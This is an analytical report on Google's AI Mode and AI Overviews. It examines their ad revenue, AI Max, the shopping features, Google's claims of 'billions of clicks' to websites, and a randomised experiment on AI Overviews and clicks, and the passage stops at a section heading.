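The hopeful reading is that AI Mode earns little because Google has only begun to put ads in it. Google is extending AI Mode ads to more countries, according to TechSpot, and the ad formats were still new in October. AI Overviews offer some precedent, since Google says they were earning about as much as ordinary results by October 2025. Long questions may even suit advertisers, because someone who explains that they have flat feet, run on gravel and want to spend under $100 reveals more than someone who types "running shoes". In April, Schindler told investors that Google's AI models could now match ads to longer, more complex searches that had been hard to earn money from.

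AI Overviews is a weaker precedent for AI Mode than it seems, because it arrived on a page that already had ads and AI Mode did not. Schindler describes AI Mode queries as early-stage, which could also be a disadvantage, since people who have not decided what to buy are usually worth less to an advertiser than people about to pay. Adding more ads would not change that. AI Mode may also have less room for ads, because one long answer can replace several searches, each with its own page of ads.

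AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as shopping on a user's behalf, may bring further change. Ross Sandler of Barclays asked on the April call how they would affect the price and volume of Google's ads. Schindler replied that Google was concentrating on users' experience and that advertising models would follow. He may well be right, but he did not forecast the effect on price or volume.

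Forrester treated most of Google's reasons for the slowdown as temporary. That is clearly correct for currency and the 2025 comparison, because both drop out of the growth rate with time. But the gap between AI Mode and ordinary Search will close only if Google finds ads that work in AI Mode. Until then, the gap will matter more each quarter if AI Mode's share of searches keeps growing.

One quarter of slower click growth isn't enough to choose between the two readings, though the evidence for erosion looks thin so far. Paid clicks were still growing at 8%, slightly faster than in the third quarter of 2025, and prices were rising too. A better test is whether growth in paid clicks picks up as ads spread through AI Mode. The first half of 2027 will be hard to judge because Alphabet will be comparing clicks with two quarters of 13% growth, so even a healthy business could report a low figure.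 The third quarter of 2027 will be compared with this year's 8%, so if growth is still weak then, a tough comparison won't explain it.

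## What Google plans for AI in Search

Google hopes to raise AI Mode's low earnings by putting more ads in it, and it also wants to let people buy things there without visiting a shop's website. In July 2026 AI Mode was running worldwide, but most of its new ad formats were tests and only a few retailers took orders through it. By November Google had extended ads in AI Mode from one country to eleven and had started showing them on follow-up questions in the United States. All the performance figures Google gave investors were its own. Outside tests of AI Max, Google's main new advertising tool, found higher costs than the company's claims imply.

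### What was live in July

On the July call, Pichai and Schindler did not always distinguish between finished products, tests and announcements. The table separates the three, using the executives' remarks on Alphabet's July and April calls.

| Plan | State in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Overviews and AI Mode as one connected experience | Live |
| Personal Intelligence (answers tailored to the user) | Live in the US |
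| Agents in Search | Restaurant booking live in several countries, more to come |
| Notebooks in Search | Mentioned without details |
| AI Max (automated matching and writing of ads) | Live, out of beta since April |
| Contextual sitelinks (extra links under a text ad, chosen to fit the conversation) | In use in AI Mode |
| Direct Offers (discounts shown in AI Mode) | Pilot with selected brands |
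| Highlighted Answers (ads placed in a list of recommendations) | In early use, after tests announced in May |
| Universal Commerce Protocol (a shared standard for buying through AI programs) | Live with a few retailers |
| Universal Cart (one basket for several shops) | Announced |

On the call, Schindler said that Google continued to "test and deploy" ad formats and that Highlighted Answers showed "early user traction", but he gave no revenue for any of them. PPC Land later wrote that advertising in AI Mode was "no longer a roadmap item" but a source of revenue, which was a generous reading of his remarks. Three months after the call, Schindler told investors that AI Mode earned less than ordinary Search.

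### A billion users, at a falling cost per answer

Joining AI Overviews to AI Mode lets someone who reads a summary on the results page continue into a conversation. It also makes AI Mode's user count harder to interpret. Pichai did not say how Google defines a user when it reports a billion a month. If asking one follow-up question under an AI Overview is enough, the merger alone will have raised the count.

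A monthly count also gives someone who tried AI Mode once the same weight as someone who uses it every day. Most of July's billion monthly users are probably occasional users. In February, PPC Land (2026) put daily users at over 75 million, and that number would have had to grow almost sevenfold in five months for even half of the monthly users to be daily ones.

People seem to use AI Mode differently from ordinary Search. In October Pichai said its queries were three times as long on average, and that one in five included voice, an image or a document, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026).

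Pichai also said that an AI Mode response cost Google less in the second quarter than at any time since launch, but again gave no figure. In April he said Google had cut the cost of "core AI responses" by more than 30% since moving AI Overviews and AI Mode to Gemini 3, one of its AI models. That figure is per response, so Google's total cost can still rise if it serves more of them. For example, if the cost per response falls 30% while the number of responses rises 50%, the total cost rises 5%. Cheaper responses make it easier for Google to profit from searches that bring in little advertising, but they don't add to Search revenue.

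### How Google matches an ad to a long question

Advertisers have traditionally picked keywords, the search terms that bring up their ads. This works well when someone searches for "oil diffuser". Google's *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026) describes a harder case, in which someone asks for low-maintenance ways to make a house smell like a fancy spa or a rainy forest. A shop that sells diffusers would like to reach this person, but the question contains none of its keywords.

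Google now uses its Gemini models to work out what such a person might want to buy. Schindler told investors that the ad system predicts both how useful an ad will be to the user and how much value it will bring the advertiser. Understanding the question better improves both predictions, so Google can show ads on searches where it previously would have shown none.

AI Max is how an advertiser lets Google do this with its ads. Advertisers add it to an existing Search campaign, and it then works roughly like this:

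1. The advertiser turns AI Max on in the campaign's settings. Google's help page notes that the features need automated bidding aimed at conversions to work effectively. A conversion is a sale, sign-up or other action that the advertiser wants.
2. Google looks for suitable searches beyond the advertiser's keywords, using the existing ads and the pages they lead to as clues. Part of this matching is "keywordless", which Search Engine Land explains as using context, behaviour and meaning to decide who sees an ad.
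3. Google writes the ad. A Google presenter quoted by PPC Land said the system starts from the advertiser's own headlines and descriptions, adds information from its website, and uses generative AI to fit the text to the user.
4. Google chooses which page of the advertiser's site to open when someone clicks. For the rainy-forest question, that might be a page of pine-scented oils instead of the home page.

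Turning on AI Max activates all of this at once, but advertisers can switch off the generated text, the choice of page or the wider matching, as Google's ads liaison explained in posts reproduced by Search Engine Roundtable. They can also exclude brands and remove text that Google has generated. With everything on, Google picks the searches, writes the ad, chooses the page and sets the bid. It also sells the click, so advertisers have good reason to check the results themselves.

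### Ads inside the answer

Ads in AI Mode can be part of the answer, whereas ads on an ordinary results page sit above or below the unpaid links. For example, when AI Mode recommends language apps for a trip, a Highlighted Answer adds a paid entry labelled "Sponsored" to the list. A Conversational Discovery ad responds directly to the user's question. Google announced both formats in May, and Marketing Brew reported at the time that they were tests.

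Both formats include what Google calls an "independent AI explainer", in which Gemini describes the product next to the advertiser's own material. The explainer is independent of the advertiser, who does not write it, but not of Google, which has an interest in users clicking the ad.

Direct Offers show a shopper a discount during the conversation. The advertiser uploads its promotions, and Google uses its models to decide when to show one. In May, Google said the models would soon also bundle products, within limits set by the advertiser. Contextual sitelinks are a smaller change. Text ads have long included extra links to specific pages on the advertiser's site, and AI Mode can now choose those links based on what the user has been asking.

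Google supports its case for these ads with a survey finding that "75% of people" make faster, more confident decisions with AI Mode. According to the footnote, Ipsos ran the survey for Google in December 2025 and questioned only people who already used AI Overviews or AI Mode for online shopping, 13,189 in all. The sample left out people who had tried these tools and given up, so the result is weak evidence about shoppers in general.

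### Four figures for investors

Google measured all four of the performance figures that Schindler gave on the July call, and he did not explain how.

Schindler said Google had achieved "a 20% improvement in showing highly relevant ads" among shopping ads. If 80 of every 100 shopping ads were already highly relevant, that could mean 96 now are, or it could mean the other 20 fell by a fifth to 16, leaving 84 highly relevant. He didn't say which he meant, what period the improvement covered, or who judges relevance. More relevant ads also don't necessarily bring more clicks or sales.

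He also said that advertisers who adopt AI Max or Performance Max get 15% more conversions or value on Search "at a similar ROAS". Performance Max is an older automated campaign type that runs across Google's properties. ROAS, or return on ad spend, is sales value divided by the cost of the ads. At an unchanged ROAS, 15% more value requires 15% more spending. A shop that made $5,000 of sales from $1,000 of ads would now make $5,750 from $1,150. The shop may well be happy with that, but its ads are no more efficient, and Google earns 15% more from it. In April, Schindler made the stronger claim that these advertisers were getting more conversions "for the same spend".

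The 15% figure may also overstate the tools' effect, because advertisers who adopt new tools early may be better run or faster growing than the rest, and their sales might have risen anyway. The fairest test would be to turn on AI Max for a random half of similar campaigns and compare the two halves.

In independent tests published in November 2025, AI Max cost more per conversion than the three traditional keyword settings in the same campaigns, according to PPC Land. Those settings are exact match, for searches with the same meaning as the keyword; phrase match, for searches that include that meaning; and broad match, for related searches.

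The tests and Google's figure can both be right, because the tests measure the cost of the added conversions, while Google's figure is an average across all conversions. Suppose keywords bring a shop 100 conversions at $20 each, and AI Max adds 15 more at $35 each. The shop now has 15% more conversions at an average of about $22, which Google could call similar. But the shop is paying $35 for each extra conversion, and it should use that figure to decide whether to keep AI Max on. Tests inside a campaign are imperfect, since keywords may match the easiest searches and leave AI Max with the harder ones. These tests also predate the improvements that Schindler said came with the end of the beta in April 2026. They are still a good reason not to accept Google's "similar" without checking it.

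Half a million advertisers had adopted AI Max by July. Schindler didn't say how many advertisers Google has, or whether one small campaign counts as adoption. A better measure, from the April call, is the share of customers' Search spending that went through AI Max and Performance Max together, which was more than 30%. Adoption is also a weak sign of satisfaction, because Google tells advertisers to use these tools to get full access to the new AI formats. Google planned to retire Dynamic Search Ads, an older automated format, in September 2026 and move its users to AI Max automatically, so any later count will probably include advertisers who never chose AI Max.

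The least clear of the four is "billions of net new searches" that Google could not really earn money from before. Schindler gave no time period, and the phrase has had more than one meaning. In an earlier statement quoted by AdExchanger, he said AI Max matched advertisers with queries "they weren't reaching before", but such queries can already have ads from competitors. The Etsy result he presented in April also used this narrower meaning, with 15% of a group of queries "net new to their business". Searches that are new to an advertiser bring Google more bidders, which may raise ad prices, but searches that had no ads at all would bring it a new source of clicks. In July he seems to have meant searches that had no ads, and Google has published nothing that shows how many there are.

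### From a question to a purchase

An AI program that shops for someone has to know what a store sells, what each item costs and how to place an order. Without a standard, each store would need a separate connection to each AI company's program. To avoid this, Google launched an open-source standard called the Universal Commerce Protocol in January 2026 with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe joined its technical council in April.

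A shopper can ask AI Mode for a moisturiser that suits dry skin. The recommendations may include ads or a Direct Offer, and the shopper can compare products by asking further questions. If the retailer has connected its checkout through the protocol, the shopper can pay without leaving AI Mode. Ulta Beauty, an American cosmetics chain, began selling some of its products this way in April. Universal Cart would let shoppers buy items from different retailers in a single checkout.

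By July, buying inside Google worked, but very few shops offered it. PPC Land reported that the software company Originality.ai scanned more than three million websites in May and found 26 public implementations of the protocol. That count understates adoption among large retailers, because the scan could miss those that connect to Google privately and most of the websites were presumably not shops. Still, Schindler named only Target and Steve Madden as newly live in July.

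Schindler also said on the July call that Booking Holdings was using Google's AI for restaurant reservations on OpenTable. Those reservations take place on OpenTable and Google supplies the technology, so this isn't evidence that bookings are moving into Search.

### What Google launched after July

Google's main step was to expand ads in AI search on 28 October, the day of its third-quarter results. Schindler told investors that Google was now extending ads in AI Overviews and AI Mode to more users and queries. Rijo (2026) reports in *Advertisers in 10 more countries can't opt out of Google's AI Mode* that Google opened AI Mode to ads in ten more countries the same day, including Canada, Australia, India and Nigeria, and planned to add Brazil, Mexico and the United Kingdom before the end of the year. Sood (2026) notes in *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* that AI Mode had until then been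 free of ads outside the United States.

Eleven countries is a small share of the more than 200 countries and territories where AI Mode is available, though the United States is by far the most valuable. Google first put ads in AI Mode there in May 2025 and took about 17 months to expand them abroad. The same step took about 14 months for AI Overviews, from October 2024 to December 2025.

Even where Google allows ads in its AI answers, it may show very few. In November 2025 the monitoring company Adthena found ads inside AI Overviews on 13 of 25,000 results pages, or about one in 1,900, according to PPC Land. A month earlier Schindler said AI Overviews earned about as much as the baseline. If Adthena's sample was typical, almost all of that revenue came from the usual ads around the overviews.

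When Google extended ads in AI Overviews in December 2025, it excluded finance, healthcare, alcohol, gambling and politics. Finance was one of the two biggest contributors to Search growth in the first half of 2026. If Google applies the same limits to AI Mode, more ads there will do little to increase revenue from finance advertisers.

The other October launch may matter more for revenue. Google said it was introducing "multiturn ads" in the United States to allow ads on follow-up questions, which implies that those questions had carried none. If so, only the first question in a conversation of five could have earned anything, which would help explain AI Mode's low earnings per query. *Google AI Mode Multiturn Ads* (Schwartz, 2026) includes screenshots of the new ads from a test on 6 November. Any effect on revenue would first appear in the fourth-quarter results.

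Google offered one piece of evidence that the ads work, saying that click-through rates in AI Mode were "already similar between sponsored and organic product list items". It gave neither rate, so both could be low. The comparison also covers only product lists, and Schwartz (2026), in *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries*, asked how ads perform against text links. Similar rates could mean that users find the ads as useful as the unpaid suggestions, or that they don't notice the label. Google could find out which by asking people who click an ad whether they knew it was one.

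Ads from ordinary Search, Shopping or Performance Max campaigns in the new countries can now appear in AI Mode automatically, and advertisers cannot turn off that placement alone, Rijo reported. Google can therefore fill AI Mode with ads without persuading each advertiser to try it. Advertisers that suspect these clicks are worth less can avoid them only by giving up other placements too.

### What happens to websites

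A retailer whose customer pays inside AI Mode still gets the order, but it may not get a visit to its website, where it could show the shopper other products or sign them up for a newsletter. The retailer also depends more on Google to recommend it. Many shops will accept this in return for a sale they might otherwise have lost.

Websites that review and compare products are in a worse position. Many earn a commission when a reader follows a link to a shop and buys something, or show ads to readers who are deciding what to buy. If a reader compares products and pays in AI Mode without visiting the review site, the site gets neither the commission nor the ad revenue, even if the answer drew on its work and linked to it.

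Pichai responds to such concerns by saying that the joined-up Search combines Google's AI with "the best of the web", and that AI features send websites billions of clicks every week. The advertising plans partly support this, because most of the ads still lead to an advertiser's site, and AI Max picks the page. But advertisers pay for those clicks, so they don't help sites that rely on unpaid links.

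Google's shopping plans are harder to reconcile with sending people to other websites. On the July call, Pichai named "end-to-end agentic experiences", meaning AI that completes a whole task, among Google's big opportunities. One such task is a purchase in AI Mode, which succeeds for Google when the user doesn't need to go elsewhere. Google can still send people to websites for information while keeping more of their shopping on its own services.

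Checkout inside Google is still too rare to have had much effect on overall traffic to websites. If it spreads, a shop could lose organic clicks while its sales through Google rise, so its owner would have to count orders as well as visits to know whether AI Mode was helping.

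## What "billions of clicks every week" can and cannot mean

Google's AI features probably do send websites billions of clicks a week. That doesn't tell us whether AI answers have reduced visits to websites, because someone who clicks a link in an AI answer might have clicked an ordinary result if the answer hadn't been there. It also doesn't tell us how much of Google's traffic now passes through AI answers, since any share from about 3% to 71% would be consistent with Google's wording.

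### What Fox and Pichai said

In the LinkedIn post of 17 July, Fox answered people who had asked whether AI in Search would end clicks on websites. He wrote that Google continued to send "billions of clicks to the web every day through Search" and was "now sending billions of clicks to websites every week through AI features". *Google Says It Still Sends 'Billions of Clicks' to Websites*, a post on the technology blog Pixel Envy, quotes the passage in full. On the earnings call of 22 July, Pichai told investors almost the same thing about AI features, and in the same sentence claimed that AI Mode was increasing the number of searches.

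Fox also posted a version on X, which PPC Land (2026) covered. One commenter called the number "a vanity metric without a denominator". In the post, Fox pointed to two recent features meant to help people reach websites. Readers can link their news subscriptions to their Google account and choose "preferred sources", whose links then carry a badge. Google had reported in May that the badge roughly doubled click-through rates, though people who choose a source presumably like it already.

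Google has made claims about clicks on its earnings calls. Pichai made the weekly claim on the call of 22 July, and on the October 2025 call he told investors that Search and its AI experiences were "sending billions of clicks to sites every day" (Pichai, 2025). Search Engine Journal covered the October remark at the time in *Google Q3 Report*. Yet its article of 25 July gives the impression that Google makes such claims only outside its earnings events, attributing them to "other sources like blog posts, interviews, and social media updates". The article's main point still holds, since Alphabet's filings contain no figure for organic clicks.

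### From "more every year" to "billions"

Google was describing its clicks to websites in "billions" long before it had AI answers. In 2021, in response to a claim that most searches end without a click to a website, Google wrote that Search sent billions of clicks to websites every day and that traffic to the open web had risen every year since Google began.

In August 2025 Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, made a weaker comparison in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (Reid, 2025). She wrote that total organic clicks had been "relatively stable" over the year and that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", meaning visits where the user doesn't quickly click back to the results.

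| Date | What Google claimed about the number of clicks | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Billions a day, and more traffic every year | All earlier years |
| August 2025 | Billions a day, and "relatively stable" in total | The year before |
| October 2025 | Billions a day | Nothing |
| July 2026 | Billions a day in total, billions a week from AI features | Nothing |
| December 2026 | Billions a week from AI features | Nothing |

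Google first claimed that traffic was growing, then that it was stable, and more recently has given only a large number. This doesn't prove that traffic fell, since executives often simplify their talking points, but if traffic were rising, Google would have good reason to say so during this dispute. Reid's comparison also predates the worldwide expansion of AI Mode, so it doesn't show what happened in 2026.

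Reid called the number of clicks "relatively stable" but wrote in the same post that people were searching more than ever. As Pixel Envy's *Google Says A.I. Search Is Just Great* pointed out, more searches with a stable number of clicks means fewer clicks per search.

### Usage, volume and quality

Search Engine Journal sorts Google's statements about websites into claims about usage, volume and quality. The grouping is useful because testing each kind requires different data.

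| Kind of claim | Example | Data that would make it testable |
|---|---|---|
| Usage | Searches are at an all-time high | The number of searches each quarter, and whether a follow-up question counts as one |
| Volume | AI features send billions of clicks a week | Clicks to sites Google doesn't own, split between AI answers and ordinary results, with the same week a year earlier |
| Quality | Google sends slightly more "quality clicks" | The share of clicks after which users return within a stated time, for similar searches with and without an AI answer |

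The usage claims are the easiest to believe and the least relevant to website traffic. The usage record set during the World Cup is an example, since people looking up a score mostly get it on Google's page. Even exact search numbers wouldn't show how many people went on to a website.

Google has been more specific about volume before. It said in a 2021 post that local results brought businesses more than 4 billion "connections" a month, of which more than 2 billion were website visits and the rest were phone calls, directions and similar actions. Those figures are also round, but they cover one identifiable part of Search and separate website visits from other actions.

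The quality claims are about what Reid has called "bounce clicks", where someone opens a page, finds a fact and leaves at once. Reid says AI Overviews mainly remove these. The August 2025 example was a search for the next full moon, where the answer on Google's page may satisfy the user and few people would miss having to open a website.

But if total clicks are stable and quality clicks are up slightly, bounce clicks can't have fallen much overall. Suppose Google sent 100 organic clicks a year ago, of which 70 were quality clicks and 30 were bounces. If the total is still about 100 and quality clicks have risen to 72, there must still be about 28 bounces. Either AI Overviews had removed few clicks by August 2025, or they had removed many and new searches had replaced them, bounces included.

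The word "quality" also reflects Google's view of a visit more than the website's. A user may return quickly because the page was bad, or because it answered the question within seconds. In the second case, the site may still have earned money from an ad. Search Engine Land's *Google says AI is boosting Search. Yes, but…* objected that Reid had supplied no data or definitions. That is slightly unfair, because Reid did define a quality click, though without saying how soon a return counts as quick. Search Engine Journal asked how much "slightly more" was and which sites were gaining or losing, but Google's post gave no numbers for either.

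### Which clicks count

A click on a source linked inside an AI answer counts, but it is less clear whether Google also counts clicks on the ordinary results below an AI Overview. Someone who reads the overview, scrolls down and opens the third result has seen an AI feature and then visited a website. If Google counts that visit, its weekly figure includes almost every organic click on results pages with an AI Overview.

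On 1 December 2026 Google defined an AI click for its Search Console reports as one where a user "clicked to your site from a generative AI feature" (Schwartz, 2026, *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*). This excludes clicks on the results below the AI summary. Google hasn't said whether it counts the "billions of clicks every week" the same way, but it repeated that claim in the same announcement, so the weekly figure more likely excludes those clicks too.

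Even under the narrow definition, it is unclear whether some clicks count. An AI Overview can contain a Top Stories box, the row of news headlines that Google has long shown in ordinary results. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, notes that Google doesn't say on its help pages whether clicks on those headlines count as AI clicks. If they do, Google could raise its AI total by moving the box into the AI Overview, without sending anyone to a website they wouldn't have visited anyway.

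Ads probably make little difference to the July figure. Most ads in AI answers lead to websites, so a paid click could count as a click "to websites", but Google was showing very few of these ads at the time. The Search Console report covers unpaid links and, according to Google's *Generative AI performance report (Search)*, draws on the same web search data as the main performance report.

Clicks to Google's own sites could matter more. YouTube is a website, and Reid wrote that people increasingly seek out videos. The 2021 post used the term "open web", which usually means sites outside the big platforms, while Fox and Pichai referred only to "websites" and "the web". A news publisher would want to know how many of the weekly clicks went to YouTube.

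### How large a share it could be

Comparing the weekly figure with the daily one gives the widest possible range for AI features' share of Search's clicks. "Billions" ordinarily suggests at least 2 billion, and most people would say "tens of billions" for anything above 10 billion. Search as a whole would then send 14 to 70 billion clicks a week, and AI features 2 to 10 billion.

| | Search sends 2 billion a day (14 billion a week) | Search sends 10 billion a day (70 billion a week) |
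|---|---|---|
| AI features send 2 billion a week | 14% | 3% |
| AI features send 10 billion a week | 71% | 14% |

What Fox wrote fits both 3%, which would make AI answers a minor source of visitors, and 71%, which would make them the main way people get from Google to the web. The range holds only if Google counts the same kinds of click in both figures.

The word "billions" is also too vague to show changes over time. If Search had sent 9 billion clicks a day in 2021 and sent 3 billion now, Google could have truthfully claimed "billions of clicks every day" in both years. There is no evidence of such a fall. Pixel Envy argued that the claim mostly means that Google still dominates web search, which seems right.

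An outside estimate can narrow the range. In March 2025 Google said that people made more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 96 billion a week. *Google Search Sends 23% Of Queries To The Open Web* (Southern, 2026) reports that 23% figure for the United States. If that share held worldwide and each of those searches led to one click, Search would send about 22 billion clicks a week to the open web, or a little over 3 billion a day. AI features would then account for 9% to 45% of those clicks.

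That estimate applies an American share to the whole world and combines it with an older count of searches. If searches have since grown by a fifth, the range becomes 8% to 38%. Even so, the estimate makes the extremes of the first table look unlikely. Wilson-Beales found that AI features brought "a noticeable minority of web clicks" to the typical site in a small group of publishers, which would fit most of the narrower range.

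### How many clicks each AI search would need to produce

Google's claim of "billions of clicks every week" could be true without people clicking often. Google said that AI Overviews passed 2.5 billion monthly users in June, according to EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users* (2026). Two billion clicks a week would average less than one per user, and 10 billion would average four.

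Clicks per search are harder to estimate because Google doesn't publish the share of searches that produce an AI answer. The table gives estimates for three possible shares of the 96 billion weekly searches.

| Share of searches with an AI answer | Clicks per 100 AI searches, at 2 billion a week | Clicks per 100 AI searches, at 10 billion a week |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 52 |
| 50% | 4 | 21 |
| 100% | 2 | 10 |

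The top right figure looks far too high, since it would mean that half of AI answers send someone to a website. The lower figures are more believable, but even they are above an early measurement. The Pew Research Center reported in July 2025 that users clicked a link inside an AI summary only 1% of the time, according to PPC Land. At that rate, even if every Google search had shown an AI answer, those answers would have produced only about 1 billion clicks a week, less than the "billions" Google claims.

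So something must differ from Pew's measurement. People may click more often now that Google has added links to its answers, and AI Mode may draw more clicks than the summaries Pew studied. The number of searches may also have grown a lot, or Google may be counting clicks on more than the links inside the answer.

Search Console's new click data weakly supports the first explanation. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad*, collected figures from ten sites with a total of about 250,000 clicks from 165 million impressions in AI features, a click-through rate of 0.15%. One very large site supplied 92.8% of the impressions, and the rate for the other nine works out at about 0.7%.

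An AI answer usually links to several sites, and Search Console counts an impression for each one. If an answer links to ten sites, a click rate of 0.7% per impression means about seven clicks per 100 answers, which is enough for "billions" if AI answers appear on roughly 30% of searches or more. A rate of 0.15% means 1.5 clicks per 100 answers, which is not enough. Data from ten sites can't show which rate is typical. But the claim no longer depends on an implausible amount of clicking, and Google would be foolish to invent a total when it gives every website owner part of the data.

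### Clicks sent and clicks replaced

Even if the claim is true on the narrowest definition, it is a gross figure, which counts the clicks that come through AI answers without subtracting those that AI answers prevent. A website owner cares about the net effect, which is the difference between the total clicks Google sends now and the total it would send without AI answers.

In the invented example below, the old results page sends 40 clicks for every 100 searches. The page with an AI answer sends 10 through the answer and 20 through the ordinary results.

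| | Searches | Clicks from AI answers | Clicks from ordinary results | All clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 1,000 | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| AI answers, same number of searches | 1,000 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| AI answers, 20% more searches | 1,200 | 120 | 240 | 360 |
| AI answers, 40% more searches | 1,400 | 140 | 280 | 420 |

In the second row, Google can truthfully report 100 clicks from AI features while websites have lost 100 clicks overall. In the last row, websites gain clicks overall because people search much more. Websites break even if searches increase by one third. Google's argument that AI search benefits websites depends on this kind of growth. Reid wrote that more searches and more links give websites more chances to be clicked, and Pichai says that AI Mode is adding searches.

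AI answers therefore increase total clicks only if they add enough searches to more than make up for the clicks they replace. In a randomised experiment, organic clicks fell 39.8% when an AI Overview appeared, according to PPC Land. Google has never published how many extra searches AI brings. Those searches may also lead to fewer clicks each than the old ones, especially if many are follow-up questions in AI Mode.

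Clicks from AI features will also rise almost automatically as Google shows AI answers on more searches. If Google put an AI answer on every results page, the total would include every click on a link in those answers, even clicks that would previously have gone to ordinary results. A larger weekly figure next year would therefore be weak evidence that websites were gaining traffic.

A year-on-year total like Reid's comes closer to the net effect, but it doesn't account for growth that would have happened without AI. If searches and clicks would both have grown 5% without AI, a stable total means a loss of about 5%.

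One website tried to measure how many of its clicks came from Google's AI features by opting out of them. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) also reports that clicks on the site's regular listings may have risen after it opted out. If they did, some of the visitors who had come through AI answers found the site anyway, and the site lost less than 21% of its clicks by opting out.

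The test measures what a single site loses by opting out, not how AI answers affect the web as a whole. When one site opts out, Google can still show an AI answer with links to its competitors. To measure what the site would receive without AI answers, Google would have to remove them from the page. Wilson-Beales makes a similar point to publishers, describing their AI clicks as the traffic "exposed if you opt out", since some readers would still arrive through ordinary results.

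### Google's case that the web is not losing traffic

Google can see every click, which gives it a large advantage over its critics. Outside studies have to rely on a panel of users, a list of keywords or a group of websites. Reid wrote that reports of dramatic declines often rested on flawed methods, isolated examples, or traffic changes that came before AI features. All three are real risks. A website can lose visitors because a competitor improved or interest in its subject faded, and its owner may wrongly blame AI.

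Reid also said that people were moving towards forums, videos, podcasts and first-hand reviews, so some sites lost traffic while others gained it. If so, a publisher could lose a third of its search visitors even while total clicks from Search stayed stable. This is plausible, but Reid didn't name any sites or say how much traffic they gained or lost, so a publisher can't tell whether its readers went to another website or stayed on Google.

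Google's 2021 post on zero-click searches rightly points out that people may refine a search before they click. Someone who searches for "sneakers", looks at the results and then searches for "black sneakers" has made one search without a click. If the second search leads to a shop, half of the searches were zero-click even though the shopper found a shop. Follow-up questions in AI Mode make this more common, so a falling click rate per search exaggerates the harm to websites. The total number of clicks is a fairer measure, but Google doesn't publish it.

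Fox's broader defence is less convincing. In a 2025 podcast interview, he said that the methods of click studies could be questioned and that "from our point of view the web is thriving", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Questions AI Overview Click Studies & Says Web Is Thriving* (2025). As evidence, he cited Pichai's statement that the web had 45% more content. But that figure doesn't measure visits. If 45% more pages shared the same number of clicks, each would get 31% fewer on average.

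Fox also argued that a paragraph or two of AI text was unlikely to replace a full, well-researched article. That is surely true for people who want to read the article, but it is less reassuring for a site whose articles people mostly opened to find one fact or to compare two products before buying.

Google has given two reasons for withholding finer data. One came in June 2026, when it launched AI reports in Search Console that showed impressions without clicks. Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) said the company was still working with website owners to understand what data they needed. Search Engine Roundtable didn't believe this and thought Google did not want owners to compare click-through rates. Website owners had been asking for click data for at least a year, so Google's explanation was hard to take seriously.

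The second reason, privacy, is better. When Google added clicks in December, it kept individual queries hidden and grouped them by topic. It said that many AI queries are one of a kind, so showing them could breach users' privacy. Someone who describes a medical problem in three sentences may well be identifiable from the text. But privacy can't explain why Google publishes no worldwide total, because you can't learn anything about one person from a count of all the clicks in a week.

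### What Google has added since July

In October, Pichai reported a five-year high in search growth. This is also a claim about usage, and it doesn't show how many searches led to a website visit.

In December, Google repeated its claim of "billions of clicks to the web every week" with no more precision than in July. It added one new figure, which Schwartz quoted with some amusement. Google said that 50% of the sites that appear in AI features every day have a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall.

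So the other half have the same rate or a lower one. Google also counts every site equally. Suppose a small blog and a large news site both have a click rate of 1% in Search overall. In AI features, the blog gets 20 clicks from 1,000 impressions, or 2%, and the news site gets 1,000 clicks from a million, or 0.1%. Half of the sites see a higher rate in AI features, but the combined rate for the two is about a tenth of their rate in Search overall.

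Early checks suggest that something like this is happening. *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* (Southern, 2026) covers another group of ten sites, whose combined click-through rate in AI features was less than half that of web search. Wilson-Beales found a lower rate in AI features on most of the sites in his group, which he said was not a fair sample. The rates for Schwartz's ten sites ranged from 0.09% to 4.74%. None of these groups is large or random enough to refute Google's figure, and their results are all compatible with it.

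The comparison with "Search overall" has another flaw. If an AI answer draws attention away from the ordinary links on the same page, it lowers their click-through rate, and with it the average that Google compares AI features with. AI features then look better partly because the ordinary links get fewer clicks. Schwartz's site probably belongs to Google's favourable half, with a rate of 0.7% in AI features and 0.4% in Search overall, but Schwartz still called the 0.4% "really bad".

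## What a randomised experiment found about AI Overviews and clicks

When an AI Overview appears, people click through to websites about 40% less often than they would without it. Saharsh Agarwal of the Indian School of Business and Ananya Sen of Carnegie Mellon University found this in early 2026 by hiding AI Overviews from a random group of Google users. Fewer than half of the searches in the experiment triggered an AI Overview, so clicks across all searches fell by about 16%. Google argues that AI features also lead people to search more. Searches would have had to rise by about a fifth to make up for the lost clicks, and the experiment found no clear rise.

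### How the experiment worked

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, used a Chrome extension that recorded what people did on Google and could change the page they saw. They recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to join studies. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine, Chrome as their only browser, and their desktop computer for more than surveys. Of the 3,710 people who started the screening, 1,065 took part, according to PPC Land. Agarwal and Sen excluded 19 people who rated search results for Google, because they might not search like ordinary users.

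Software assigned each participant at random to one of three groups:

- 396 people saw Google's normal results page, including any AI Overviews.
- 374 people saw the same page without AI Overviews. The extension removed each one as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the gap.
- 295 people went to AI Mode for every search.

The extension tracked each person for two weeks between 7 January and 10 February 2026. It logged their searches, clicks and scrolling, the results Google showed them, and the time they spent on the websites they opened. When it hid an AI Overview, it recorded that Google had produced one. Agarwal and Sen could therefore compare searches that showed an AI Overview in one group with searches in the other group where the extension had hidden one.

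After the two weeks, participants rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it, each on a five-point scale. Over 95% of the first two groups had noticed no change to Google or weren't sure if they had, so few people can have changed their behaviour because they knew what was being tested.

Agarwal and Sen (2026) registered their plan, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, the day before data collection began. They named clicks as a main outcome, which made it harder to pick a flattering measure afterwards. They had hoped for about 1,500 participants but calculated that 125 per group would be enough to detect a five-percentage-point change in clicks.

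### The effect on clicks

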